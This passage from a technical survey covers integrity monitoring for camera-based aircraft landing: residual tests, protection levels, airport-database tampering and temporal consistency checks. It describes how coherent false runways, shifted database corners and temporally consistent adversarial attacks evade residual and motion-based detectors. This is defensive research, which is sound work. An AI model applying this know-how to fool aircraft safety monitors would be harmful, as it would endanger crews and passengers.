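| Vision model | 1 pixel | 1 pixel | 1 pixel |
| Combined | | 41 pixels | 41 pixels |

The attack's 10 m error moves the near corners by 37 pixels, which is less than one standard deviation, so a simple corner-distance test would miss it. An overlap test does no better, because a heading error of 0.3 degrees lowers the overlap to 0.54, more than the attack does.

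Fortunately, a heading error ψ moves every corner by about the same amount, while a sideways displacement y moves near corners further than far ones. A corner at distance Z moves by f(ψ + y/Z), so subtracting the far shift from the near shift removes the heading error:

$$\Delta u_{\mathrm{near}} - \Delta u_{\mathrm{far}} = f\,y\left(\frac{1}{Z_{\mathrm{near}}} - \frac{1}{Z_{\mathrm{far}}}\right)$$

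For the false 10 m, this gives a difference of 22 pixels. Mounting and timing errors cancel along with the heading error, leaving an expected error of about 3.4 pixels, so the difference caused by the attack is more than six times the expected error. Comparing edge angles uses the same effect. At 6 km the pixel difference is only 4, with an expected error of about 1.5, so the test gets much stronger as the aircraft approaches.

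After the subtraction, the check can't detect an attack that shifts all four corners equally. That attack does less harm, though, because it makes the aircraft appear to have turned rather than changed position.

This result also depends on a good satellite position, because comparing runways in the image does not correct errors in the reference position. Suppose jamming removes the satellite position and a Category I localizer supplies the sideways position instead. The standard permits a localizer misalignment of 17 m at 2 km, which produces a difference of about 37 pixels even when nothing is wrong with the camera.

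Klushyn and colleagues treat camera calibration as exact when they convert pixel uncertainty into position uncertainty, and they name the leftover calibration error as one reason their position uncertainties are less reliable. Better keypoints can't remove that error. A designer who uses the absolute position of the corners has to measure the camera's mounting angle on each aircraft and confirm that it doesn't change as the fuselage flexes and heats or cools.

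### Why the pose must come from elsewhere

If the software projects the runway from the pose that the camera system calculated, a coherent false runway passes the check because the predicted corners land exactly on the false ones.

A partly independent pose causes a milder version of the problem. If a filter blends the camera's false 10 m with the satellite position and settles on 8 m, projecting from there leaves only 2 m of the error visible. The difference between the near and far shifts drops from 22 pixels to about 4, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary error. The projection therefore needs a navigation solution that has never included the camera. (A spoofed satellite position would shift the projection too.)

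Recent research on learned keypoints mostly uses the airport data to calculate the pose. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes such a pipeline, as do Klushyn and colleagues and Theau and Ducoffe. In these designs, the match to surveyed corners doesn't verify anything without a second pose. Klushyn and colleagues recognise this gap and list navigation-level integrity checks among the safeguards that could make their model safe to integrate.

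Yu and colleagues do use inertial data, but in ways that make it less useful as a check. They project the surveyed runway from the inertial pose, search only the surrounding part of the image, and discard lines whose angle or distance doesn't fit the prediction. They also feed the pose solver synthetic points calculated from the inertial pose and airport data. On flight data from a Y-12 aircraft at Pucheng airport, they measured position errors within 1 m at heights between 40 and 90 m. The design is sensible for accuracy, but its result partly repeats the inertial pose, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. Unless the software records the lines it discards, it also loses evidence of an attack.

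Kraïem and colleagues took more care to keep the image tracker independent of the later fusion step. They didn't use satellite positions or the estimated aircraft state for routine tracking of the runway, because errors shared between the two steps would distort the result. A satellite position starts the tracker, which then follows the image alone. At intervals, the software compares the tracked area with the area predicted from the estimated state, and if they differ by too many pixels, it restarts the tracker from the estimate. This has two drawbacks for security. The estimate includes earlier camera measurements, and the software responds to a large difference by restarting the tracker without raising an alarm, as a security monitor would.

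### Lessons from synthetic vision

Synthetic vision systems draw the outside view for the pilot from stored terrain and airport data and the aircraft's position and attitude. They perform the same projection for a different purpose. Researchers have worried for decades about what happens when the displayed view is wrong.

One idea was to show pilots a live sensor image alongside the synthetic one and let them notice any mismatch. *Evaluation of Alternate Concepts for Synthetic Vision Flight Displays* (Parrish, Busquets and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1994 simulation with 12 airline pilots that compared a plain overlay of the sensor image with a display that also detected runway edges and warned of misalignment. Pilots flew poorly and sometimes unsafely with the plain overlay. They commented that the synthetic runway was so compelling that they could easily ignore the sensor image.

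Bailey, Kramer and Prinzel report in *Fusion of Synthetic and Enhanced Vision for All-Weather Commercial Aviation Operations* that four pilots in that experiment flew to touchdown on the synthetic runway despite a visible sideways error. In another simulation they review, pilots monitoring automatic landings missed a misaligned database in 50% of runs with the sensor image on a head-up display, and in 33% with either of two head-down arrangements. They conclude that several studies favour running the comparison automatically and telling the pilot only when it fails. This evidence weighs against relying on a crew to spot a 10 m error on a screen, though the sensor image was the trustworthy one in these experiments.

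Automatic monitors began with terrain. Uijt de Haag, Sayre and colleagues (2001), in *Flight Test Results of a Synthetic Vision Elevation Database Integrity Monitor*, flew one on Ohio University's DC-3. They subtracted the radar altimeter reading from the satellite height to get the elevation of the ground below, then compared this with the stored elevation. If p is the difference at each moment and σ its expected standard deviation, their test statistic is

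$$T = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{50} p(t_i)^2$$

They added up 50 seconds of readings and set the alarm at T = 96, for a false alarm probability of 1 in 10,000. With σ at about 19 m, nearly all of it from the terrain data, the smallest constant error they could detect with a 1 in 10 million chance of missing it was 34 m. This monitor would be too coarse for the running example, and too slow because the aircraft reaches the runway threshold in 29 seconds.

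The flights also showed that coarse terrain data can cause false alarms. With elevations spaced 3 arc-seconds apart (roughly 90 m), the monitor stayed below its alarm threshold on every approach. With spacing ten times coarser, it repeatedly raised an alarm over rough ground because the software interpolated between points that missed the hills and valleys. *Terrain database integrity monitoring for synthetic vision systems*, a 2005 journal article, concludes that such a monitor can support certification of a terrain database for "essential" uses. Uijt de Haag and colleagues place low-visibility navigation near airports in the more demanding "critical" class.

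A downward-looking sensor is also poor at detecting a sideways shift in the terrain database, especially over flat land. In *Real-Time Integrity Monitoring of Stored Geo-Spatial Data Using Forward-Looking Remote Sensing Technology*, Young, Harrah and Uijt de Haag (2002) therefore used an airliner's weather radar to look ahead. Hills cast shadows in the radar return, and the software compared the position of each shadow's edge with the position calculated from the terrain data. With data from a Boeing 757 flight in Colorado, the differences averaged about zero. When the researchers shifted the database 1 km sideways, the average rose to 18 range bins of 150 m each. The method can therefore detect a gross error, but a single bin is 15 times the false offset in the running example. Cooper and Young (2005) later applied machine vision to the same shadow comparison in *Database Integrity Monitoring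 for Synthetic Vision Systems Using Machine Vision and SHADE*.

Young and colleagues chose not to use the terrain database to decide where to point the radar. They accepted that doing so could help, but judged that keeping the two sources completely separate would give higher integrity. The same argument applies to a camera system that searches for a runway only where the database predicts one, because it can't report a runway anywhere else.

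Later work used radar to locate the runway itself. *Flight Test Evaluation of Situation Awareness Benefits of Integrated Synthetic Vision System*, by Prinzel, Kramer and colleagues, describes 2004 flights of a Gulfstream V with a modified weather radar that could estimate the runway's position. The researchers deliberately shifted the database on some approaches. Pilots rated the database alerts 6.4 out of 7 for effectiveness, which is encouraging for the display but is not a detection rate. A Rockwell Collins patent, *Weather radar enabled low visibility operation system and method* (Jinkins, 2019), proposes confirming position, attitude and the database together by comparing a radar image with one drawn from the airport database. Aviation Week's *Rockwell Collins Touts Early Success Using Weather Radar As Runway-Finder* describes the company as cautiously optimistic after flight trials.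 Radar would be valuable against visual attacks because paint and projected light that fool a camera should barely change a radar echo, although its resolution may limit it to catching cases where the camera has picked out the wrong runway or a taxiway.

### When the database is wrong

Young and colleagues describe four possible outcomes when a sensor is compared with stored data. The two can agree because both are right or because both are equally wrong, and they can disagree because the sensor is wrong or because the data is. The monitor can't detect the case where both are equally wrong. Young and colleagues expected this to be very rare, which is reasonable for unrelated faults, but an attacker who can alter both sources can cause it deliberately.

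Ordinary errors in airport data are common enough to matter. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners worldwide and found it typically a few metres off, and more where maintenance or repainting had moved the markings. To correct it, they took a simulated overhead image of each threshold, used a detector trained on 500 hand-labelled images to find the threshold's lower corners, and projected those corners back to coordinates. This method aligns the data with a particular set of images, so they needed a separate corrected database for each image source. The corrected data suits training a model, but an aircraft needs coordinates surveyed on the ground. International rules require published threshold coordinates to be accurate to 1 m.

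Even correct database coordinates can mark a different feature from the one the vision model detects. At some airports the landing threshold lies well beyond the start of the pavement, perhaps to clear an obstacle or because of construction. If the database gives a threshold 300 m beyond the pavement's edge and the model detects the edge, the near corners appear about 68 pixels too low in the image and the runway looks 300 m too long. A designer has to specify which of the two the model should detect and train it accordingly.

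A closed runway is harder to catch because its position, shape and edge angles all match the surveyed data, and the only visible difference may be a large painted or illuminated X. Airlines normally load new navigation data every 28 days and rely on separate notices for changes in between, so the software has to read those notices too. Young, Uijt de Haag and Sayre warn in *Using X-band Weather Radar Measurements to Monitor the Integrity* that database updates may not arrive as changes occur. The pilots in the Gulfstream flights rated alerts about closed runways as completely essential.

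Tampering can be more precise than these errors. If someone moves all four stored corners 10 m to the left, the position computed by the camera system moves by the same amount, with no extra residual. Projecting the stored corners from a satellite position reveals the shift, because the predicted corners are again 22 pixels away from the detected ones. This test can't show whether the camera, the satellites or the database is at fault, and it fails if the attacker also shifts the runway's appearance by the same 10 m.

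The guidance may depend on the same data. Kraïem and colleagues convert their estimated position into ILS-style deviations using reference points calculated from the runway's database entry, so shifting that entry also shifts the autopilot's target path. If the aircraft's position comes from the camera and the same altered corners, the two errors cancel and the aircraft stays on the real centreline, but if it comes from satellites, the aircraft flies 10 m to the left. A genuine localizer signal would show the displacement if it were accurate enough, since its beam doesn't depend on the aircraft's database.

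### Protecting the data

Aviation standards mainly protect data from accidental damage between the surveyor and the aircraft. ICAO's Annex 15, quoted by Young and colleagues, defines integrity as the assurance that nobody has altered a value since its origin or last authorised amendment. The American standards body RTCA set out how suppliers should process the data without making it worse than the original in DO-200A, which it replaced with DO-200B in 2015. A surveyor's mistake can therefore pass through a fully compliant process and reach the aircraft uncorrected. Young and colleagues expected most terrain data to carry only this kind of assurance, because validating the source would cost too much.

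Suppliers commonly attach a cyclic redundancy check to an airport database, a short number calculated from the file that reveals accidental changes. It offers little protection against an attacker, who can edit the file and calculate a new number. A digital signature is much stronger because producing a valid one requires the supplier's secret key. The aircraft itself should verify the signature when the database is loaded, since a check on the maintenance laptop can't be trusted if the laptop is compromised. Signatures don't help if the attacker changes the coordinates before the supplier signs them. Comparing databases from two suppliers may catch the change, unless both copied the same national publication.

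Airlines could also record the average gap between predicted and detected corners at each runway during their own landings. If the gap changes for the whole fleet on the day of a database update, the new data is the likely cause. A change on one aircraft suggests that its camera has moved. If the gap changes for every aircraft at one runway between updates, someone should inspect the runway.

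## Setting the alarm: residual tests and protection levels

Each of these comparisons produces a number, and the designer has to decide how large it may become before the software rejects the camera's result. Satellite navigation already has a method for this, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to solve for its position and clock error, and it usually has more in view, so it can test whether all the measurements fit a single position. Runway corners also supply more measurements than the solver needs. Valentin and colleagues adapted the RAIM fault test to these corner measurements in 2025, and Bruvik and colleagues added protection levels a year later.

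### From pixel positions to a residual

As a simplified case, suppose the camera's orientation is known and the software estimates only the sideways offset, using one near corner and one far corner. In the running example, each metre the aircraft moves to the right shifts the near corner 3.7 pixels left and the far corner 1.5 pixels left. If the network reports shifts of 37 and 15 pixels, an offset of 10 m fits both. If it reports 37 and 0, no offset fits both. The least-squares estimate is then 8.6 m, which predicts shifts of 32 and 13 pixels and leaves errors of 5 and −13 pixels, called the residual.

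With all four corners and a full pose, the same idea becomes

$$z = Hx + v + f$$

The vector z lists the differences between the measured corner coordinates and those expected at a reference pose close to the true one. The vector x is the correction to that pose, and H gives how many pixels each coordinate moves per unit of correction. The vector v is random noise, and f is the fault, which is zero when nothing is wrong. The software divides each row by the standard deviation that the network reports for that coordinate, so every element of v has a variance of 1. Perspective is not linear, so the equation holds only near the reference pose.

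The least-squares estimate and its residual are

$$\hat{x} = H^{\dagger} z, \qquad H^{\dagger} = (H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}$$

$$r = z - H\hat{x} = (I - HH^{\dagger})(v + f)$$

The last expression does not contain the true correction x, so the residual depends only on the part of the noise and faults that no change of pose could produce.

### Where to put the threshold

Without a fault, the squared length of the residual follows a chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squared independent normal variables, here one for each spare measurement. Four corners leave two spare measurements when the solver estimates the full pose, and five when it takes the orientation from another source.

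The designer picks an acceptable false-alarm probability and solves for the threshold τ:

$$P(\chi^2_{n-m} > \tau^2) = P_{\mathrm{FA}}$$

where n is the number of measurements and m the number of unknowns. For 1 false alarm in 100,000 images, τ is 4.8 with two spare measurements and 5.6 with five. (At 30 images a second, the running example's 29-second approach contains 870 images, so a budget per approach has to be tighter.) The software raises the alarm when the length of r exceeds τ.

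A fault moves the distribution outward by

$$\lambda = \|(I - HH^{\dagger})f\|$$

which is the length of the fault's detectable part. If λ is about equal to τ, the test misses the fault roughly half the time, because noise is as likely to shorten the residual as to lengthen it. To miss it only 1 time in 80, λ must reach about 7.0 with two spare measurements and 7.5 with five. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms also raises the size of fault that can get through.

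### The test on runway images

Valentin and colleagues tried the test on LARD, an open dataset of runway images, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. They cropped each image around the runway, which simulates a perfect detector. Their three networks located the runway's corners with mean errors between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels and ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

The test depends on accurate uncertainty estimates from the network. During training, the loss function penalised both errors that were large relative to the stated uncertainty and stated uncertainties that were too large. The trained network was well calibrated but slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest enlarging every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. Uncertainties that are too small make residuals look too large and cause more false alarms, while uncertainties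 that are too large make the test less sensitive. The paper's claim that mild underconfidence keeps sensitivity high contradicts this. A better argument for the 20% increase is that it also raises the protection level by 20%, which keeps the error bound conservative even though the test is less sensitive.

To see whether the test catches a serious mistake, they took a case in which the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close, and they applied the same error to the rest of the validation set. The resulting residuals were clearly separated from the normal ones because, they explain, no plausible aircraft pose fits both the correct corners and the misplaced ones.

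That separation may not hold on every approach. In the running example, moving the far end 184 m closer shifts each far corner about 6 pixels down and 1.4 pixels outward. A solver that also estimates orientation can fit the downward movement with a pitch change of less than 0.1 degrees and a height error of under 3 m. Only the outward movement remains, so λ is only about 2, below the threshold of 4.8. Shorter runways and closer views make the mistake easier to detect.

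The algorithm printed in the paper mistakenly rejects an image when the chi-squared probability density at the measured value exceeds a threshold. With two spare measurements, that density is highest for a perfect fit, so the printed rule would reject the best images and accept the worst. The rest of the paper describes a test that compares the length of the residual with τ.

### How a protection level works

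Passing the test doesn't prove that the position is right. A fault may be just small enough to escape, and the crew or autopilot needs to know how wrong the position could be in that case. Bruvik and colleagues calculate a protection level for each direction j. It is the smallest distance PL for which the following probability, added up over all the kinds of fault considered, stays within the integrity budget:

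$$P\left(|\hat{x}_j - x_j| > \mathrm{PL}_j \ \text{and} \ \|r\| < \tau\right)$$

The calculation starts with a list of fault hypotheses, each a set of corners assumed to be wrong. A hypothesis can be included only if the remaining corners are enough to determine the pose. If k of the n corners are bad and the pose has m unknowns, this requires k ≤ n − m/2. Four corners therefore allow one bad corner when the solver estimates orientation and two when it doesn't.

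The next step is to divide the budget. In their worked case, the total integrity risk is 1 in 100,000, and half of it goes to ordinary noise. The other half covers faults. Each corner has an assumed fault probability of 1 in 10,000, so the chance that one of the four is wrong is 4 in 10,000. The test can then afford to miss 1 fault in 80:

$$P_{\mathrm{MD}} = \frac{0.5 \times 10^{-5}}{4 \times 10^{-4}} = 0.0125$$

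This gives the detection boundaries of 7.0 and 7.5. The test can be this lenient only because the assumed faults are so rare.

For each hypothesis, the software then finds the worst direction in which the fault could push the corners. It measures this with the failure-mode slope:

$$g_j = \frac{|e_j^{\top} H^{\dagger} f|}{\|(I - HH^{\dagger})f\|}$$

The vector e_j picks out direction j. The numerator is the position error that the fault causes and the denominator is its detectable part, so a steep slope means a lot of error for little residual. Multiplying the steepest slope by the detection boundary λ̄ gives the largest error that a fault is likely to cause without an alarm. Adding an allowance for noise gives the protection level:

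$$\mathrm{PL}_j = \left(\max_S g_{S,j}\right)\bar{\lambda} + k\,\sigma_j$$

S runs over the fault hypotheses, σ_j is the standard deviation of the estimate, and k is about 4.6 for this budget.

When the orientation is known, the sideways protection level in the running example is about 2.5 m, the sum of a fault term and a noise term. Moving one near corner sideways by 1 pixel changes the estimated offset by 0.12 m and adds 0.55 to λ. The worst direction is slightly steeper, with a slope of 0.22 m per unit, so the fault term is 0.22 × 7.5 ≈ 1.6 m. With 1 pixel of noise on each coordinate, σ is 0.18 m and the noise term is 0.8 m. Covering two bad corners at once raises the protection level to about 4 m, because the two near corners can move together.

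### What the simulations found

Bruvik and colleagues computed protection levels for a simulated approach along a 3-degree path. At 2 km with four corners, when the solver estimated both orientation and position, the along-track level exceeded 700 m and the sideways and height levels were between 24 and 52 m. When orientation was supplied from outside, the along-track level fell to under 140 m, the sideways level to about 2.5 m, and the height level to about 6 m.

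Distance is the weakest direction because, when the corners are seen head-on, moving along the approach and pitching the camera shift them in nearly the same way. Supplying the orientation removes that ambiguity and separates roll from sideways movement, which can barely be distinguished using four corners on flat ground.

Adding keypoints along the runway edges also lowers the protection level. In a simulation 1 km from the threshold with orientation unknown, the along-track protection level dropped from over 400 m with four keypoints to about 32 m with 20 and below 26 m with 30. With five or more keypoints, the method can also cover two simultaneous faults. When there are many keypoints, the noise term shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, and the fault term shrinks faster. Both terms are proportional to the pixel noise, so halving the noise halves the protection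 level.

*Integrity of Visual Navigation* (Zhu, Meurer and Günther, 2022) lists an alert limit of at most 10 m for instrument landings. Of the simulated protection levels at 2 km, only the sideways and height levels with known orientation are within this limit.

### How far the assumptions hold

These figures come from simulated corners with random noise added, and no neural network was used. Bruvik and colleagues leave tests on real runway images to future work. Several of the assumptions strongly affect the result.

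The position-only results assume that the orientation has no error. A typical heading error of 0.3 degrees moves all four corners by 38 pixels. The sideways estimate would then be off by about 12 m and the residual would be about 30, so the alarm would sound on almost every image. A more realistic design treats the inertial orientation as three extra measurements, each with its own uncertainty. With uncertainties of 0.3 degrees for heading and 0.1 degrees for pitch and roll, the same formula gives a sideways protection level of about 15 m at 2 km, which is six times the published figure and above the 10 m alert limit. Better inertial units, more keypoints or a closer view would reduce the protection level.

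The assumed fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per corner matters mostly because it determines how likely two corners are to fail together. At that rate, the probability that two of the four corners fail together is 6 × 10⁻⁸, a negligible part of a budget of 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100 per corner, it is about 6 × 10⁻⁴, or 60 times the whole budget. The budget is also generous, since Zhu and colleagues list 10⁻⁷ for Category I landings and 10⁻⁹ for Categories II and III. Double faults alone would exceed the 10⁻⁹ limit even at the assumed rate.

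Experience with other camera systems suggests much higher fault rates. Li and Waslander (2019), in *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization*, note that more than 10% of the features a drone matches between its camera and its map can be wrong. Those features are generic high-contrast points. A network trained on runway corners should make fewer errors, but nobody has yet shown that it makes a thousand times fewer.

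Using 30 keypoints helps as much as it does in the simulation only if their errors are independent. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.2, averaging 30 of them would reduce the standard deviation to 48% of a single error's, compared with 18% for independent errors. Haze, blur or a wrongly identified edge would affect many keypoints at once. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test weakens as errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect a fault at all if the errors are perfectly correlated.

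The threshold assumes Gaussian noise, but it lies far out in the tail of the distribution, where there is little data to check that assumption. Klushyn and colleagues explain that the tails may be heavier than a normal distribution predicts because the usual training objective for this family of networks gives very large errors almost no weight, so training does little to correct them. Their runway data came much closer to a normal distribution than their general test images did. Still, if the residuals followed a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a common model for heavy tails, the false-alarm rate with two spare measurements would be about 1 in 220 instead of 1 in 100,000.

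The test divides each error by a standard deviation that comes from the network being checked. If an altered image raises the network's reported uncertainty from 1 pixel to 5, the residual shrinks to a fifth of its value. The protection level also grows fivefold, so a system that compares it with the alert limit would become unavailable. A design that uses only the residual test lacks this safeguard.

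Li and Waslander tested RAIM-style protection levels on real data from a small drone flying in a machine hall, where a laser tracker recorded its true position. With the default noise setting, the usual bound of three standard deviations contained the true error along one axis in only 22 to 54% of frames, depending on the flight. The protection level contained it in about 85% of frames on one flight and about 95% on the other four. These figures are still well short of the 99.7% that three standard deviations should contain, and far below aviation requirements. Li and Waslander suspect that errors in the map caused the worst result. Bruvik and colleagues' formula likewise has no term for errors in the surveyed runway coordinates.

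Zhu and colleagues argue that designers can't apply satellite methods to cameras unchanged. A satellite receiver looks for a signal whose exact structure is known, whereas a camera records whatever is in front of it. Finding features in an image also tends to produce consistent biases, sometimes in more than half of the measurements, and the size of these biases depends on the local lighting. The software may also match a feature to the wrong point on the map. For instance, two parallel runways of the same size fit each other's coordinates perfectly. Even with perfect measurements, the solver can settle on a wrong pose whose residual is nearly as small as the right one's.

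Zhu and colleagues propose monitoring every stage separately: the brightness of the image, the positions of the features, the matching, and the final pose. Motion blur, for example, can shift every feature by a similar amount, which may leave no trace in the residual, but software can detect the blur in the image itself. The same approach would catch an attack that floods the camera with light, but it would do little against a clean, sharp picture of a runway in the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues left networks that go directly from image to pose out of their framework because they knew of no tools that could guarantee the result.

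### A bound that needs no fault rate

Conformal prediction assumes neither a normal distribution nor a fault rate. It measures the network's errors on a set of images with known answers, then uses those errors to set the margin around new predictions. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies it to the boxes a detector draws around runways. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) use Yang and Pavone's version, which covers the whole pose.

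For each calibration image, the software multiplies each keypoint's error by the network's confidence in that keypoint and keeps the largest product as the image's score. To cover the truth 90% of the time, it sets τ to the score that about 90% of the calibration images stay below. On a new image, it draws a disc of radius τ/p around each predicted keypoint, where p is the confidence. The result is the set of all poses that would put every keypoint inside its disc. An empty set serves as a warning, much as a large residual does.

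The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, which in practice means that both come from the same distribution. Chenni and colleagues calibrated on synthetic pictures of a satellite and tested on real ones. In up to 43.5% of the test images, the method's set of plausible poses didn't contain the true one. They reduced this to at most 3.3% by making the synthetic calibration images look like real ones.

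The method needs about N calibration images to guarantee an error rate of 1 in N, so an aviation risk budget of 10⁻⁷ would require ten million. The guarantee is also an average over all images, so it can hold overall and still fail in fog. An attacked image violates the method's main assumption because the attacker chose it to differ from the calibration set.

Another option is to learn the bound from data. In *Data-driven protection levels for camera and 3D map-based safe urban localization*, Gupta and Gao train a network to estimate a car's position error by comparing the camera image with a 3D map from several candidate positions, then compute protection levels from the spread of the estimates. This captures some effects that are hard to model, but it makes the monitor another learned system that unfamiliar or manipulated images could mislead.

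### Errors that leave no residual

An attacker has no reason to respect a list of fault hypotheses. Suppose the attack adds Hc to the measurements, where c is any change of pose. Then

$$\hat{x}' = H^{\dagger}(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

$$r' = z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = r$$

The attack moves the estimate by exactly c and leaves the residual unchanged, so no choice of threshold can detect it. Bruvik and colleagues therefore need to restrict the faults before they can calculate a finite protection level.

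The coherent false runway is an error of this kind, because its shifts of 37 and 15 pixels equal 10 m times the sideways column of H. The test passes, and if orientation is assumed exact, the sideways protection level stays at 2.5 m while the true error is 10 m.

Knowing the orientation doesn't change this, since it removes only the orientation columns from H. But the attacker then has to be more precise. If the near corners move 37 pixels, an error of more than about 4 pixels in the far corners' movement would probably set off the alarm. When the solver estimates heading instead, any combination of near and far shifts fits a displacement plus a turn.

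The table gives λ for several changes to the image in the running example, calculated from the linear model with 1 pixel of noise.

| Change to the detected corners | Orientation estimated (alarm at 4.8) | Orientation known exactly (alarm at 5.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Near corners 37 pixels left, far corners 15 | 0 | 0 |
| All four corners 37 pixels left | 0 | 29 |
| One near corner 37 pixels sideways | 4 | 20 |
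| One near corner 37 pixels up or down | 10 | 27 |
| Far end of the runway 184 m too close | 2 | 6 |

The test is designed to catch errors like a single moved corner, and it easily detects either version when the orientation is known exactly. When the orientation is unknown, it would miss the sideways movement more often than not, because the solver can fit most of the change by placing the aircraft about 400 m further from or closer to the runway and 8 m to one side. Orientation from an inertial system of ordinary accuracy helps only slightly, because a sideways movement of 37 pixels is within the normal heading error. A few extra keypoints along each edge would make a single displaced corner much easier to detect.

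After an alarm, the software might try to discard the bad corner and continue. This doesn't work with four corners if the solver estimates orientation, because any three of them fit some pose perfectly and nothing indicates which one to drop. With more keypoints, discarding can help the attacker. Li and Waslander's method repeatedly removes the feature that fits worst, on the assumption that good measurements agree and bad ones scatter. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, 60% of the measurements share the same large bias, so software that rejects the minority would discard the correct ones. An attacker could produce this situation by moving most of the keypoints consistently.

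Power-grid engineers face the same problem, because they also estimate a system's state from redundant measurements and check the residuals for bad data. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) gives the result above for false meter readings. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extend it to nonlinear systems, where residual tests may fail whenever the false measurements together describe a physically possible state. They also show that this limit doesn't depend on the attacker knowing the system in detail. Similarly, someone who lays out a convincing false runway 10 m to the left of the real one doesn't need to know H, because perspective moves every corner by the right amount.

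Detecting a false position therefore requires a position measurement from a source other than the image, which adds a row to z and H. Suppose a satellite receiver measures the sideways offset with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the orientation comes from a typical inertial unit. The false runway no longer fits every row, so λ rises from 0 to about 9, against a threshold of 5.8, and the alarm would almost certainly sound. A Category I localizer whose bends barely meet the standard has a standard deviation of about 10 m. Using it instead of the satellite receiver would raise λ to only about 1, and the attack would go undetected. The attack would also go undetected if the attacker shifted the satellite position by the same 10 m, since the false pose would then fit the new row as well.

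## Checking camera outputs over time and against how aircraft fly

When satellite positions are unavailable and the localizer is too coarse, a monitor can still compare the camera's output with the aircraft's movement. An approach produces hundreds of images, and the positions estimated from them must be consistent over time, which a single image's residual cannot test. The software can check whether the runway moves through the image as the measured motion predicts, whether an aircraft could fly the path formed by the estimated positions, and whether that path matches the inertial sensor data.

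### Motion from one frame to the next

At 30 images a second, the aircraft in the running example flies 2.3 m between frames, and the near end of the runway widens by about 0.2 pixels in the image. A rotation of 0.01 degrees shifts the whole image by 1.3 pixels. The software therefore has to use the gyroscopes to correct for rotation and compare images a second or more apart. Over one second, the near end should widen from 184 to 190 pixels.

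The runway's growth in the image as the aircraft approaches provides a check on distance. If an attacker has made the runway look 10% narrower, the distance reported by the camera shrinks at 78 m/s, while the inertial system measures 70 m/s. After 10 seconds the near end is 254 pixels wide, rather than the 241 predicted from the camera's first reported position. An attack that shifts the runway without changing its size produces no such mismatch, because every reported position is wrong by the same amount and the differences between them are correct.

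Research on learned detectors has mostly looked for another kind of inconsistency. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) used optical flow, an estimate of how each part of a picture moves between frames, to build an artificial version of the current frame from earlier ones. It ran the vision model on both versions and treated a large difference between the outputs as a sign of attack. The method caught more than 95% of attacked frames in tasks including object detection, and took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. It did almost as well when the attacker had access to the detector. However, Xiao and colleagues tested only attacks that make small changes people would not notice. Such changes depend on precise pixel values, which rebuilding the frame disturbs, whereas paint on the ground would appear in the rebuilt frame too.

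Man, Muller and colleagues made this criticism of AdvIT in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, noting that adversarial patches can stay consistent from frame to frame. Their own detector, PercepGuard, uses a neural network to predict what an object is from how its bounding box moves and changes shape, without looking at the pixels. It raises an alarm if the vision system has given the object a different label. PercepGuard detected up to 99% of ordinary patch attacks with at most 5% false alarms, but only 85.6% when the attacker also tried to evade it. Adding the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object raised the detection rate for these evasive attacks to 99% in simulation. This is encouraging for aircraft, which measure their own motion much better than cars do.

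Later attacks have been harder to catch. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts the boxes around other vehicles without changing their labels, and PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. This attack is closer to the runway problem, where the vision model correctly detects a runway but misplaces it.

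*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a person by camera. The attack makes the drone misjudge its distance from the person and fly too close. PercepGuard raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases, but in only 2.8% after the researchers redesigned the attack to stay consistent over time. The redesigned attack was almost as effective. The researchers tested a version of PercepGuard that uses only bounding boxes, so the result doesn't show that the version with speed data would fail.

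Xie and colleagues also tested VOGUES, a detector that checks whether a person's body parts move naturally. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) had reported in *VOGUES* that evading it required changes 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks. Xie and colleagues reduced its alarm rate from 88.8% to 52.4%, below the 66.3% for an ordinary umbrella used as a harmless comparison. They had to adapt VOGUES to follow a single object and retrain part of it, so this is weaker evidence against the original design. A third detector, VisionGuard, compares a drone's movements with predictions from its earlier movements. In simulation, it missed the attack at every setting they tried, including settings at which it raised alarms during normal tracking.

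*AD$^2$* (2026) proposes a classifier that checks for inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. On an aircraft, a second camera could expose tampering with the first, but paint on the ground would appear in both cameras' images.

Tracking an object can also make an intermittent attack more effective. *SoK*, a review of 121 papers by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), points out that a tracker can turn an error that appears in only some frames into a continuous one. Ferreira and colleagues track the runway, so a designer adopting their approach should give the monitor the individual detections as well as the smoothed track.

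### What an aircraft can fly

Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that always holds for a physical system because the system's state follows physical laws. For an aircraft, the simplest invariants are limits on speed, descent rate, bank and acceleration. A false 10 m jump to the right between two frames implies a sideways speed of 300 m/s, more than four times the forward speed, so the software can reject it immediately.

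If the error appears gradually, these limits are much weaker. An aircraft moves sideways by banking, and in a coordinated turn the sideways acceleration is g tan φ, where φ is the bank angle. The shortest time to move a distance Δy and stop again, ignoring the time to roll, is

$$t = 2\sqrt{\frac{\Delta y}{g\tan\varphi}}$$

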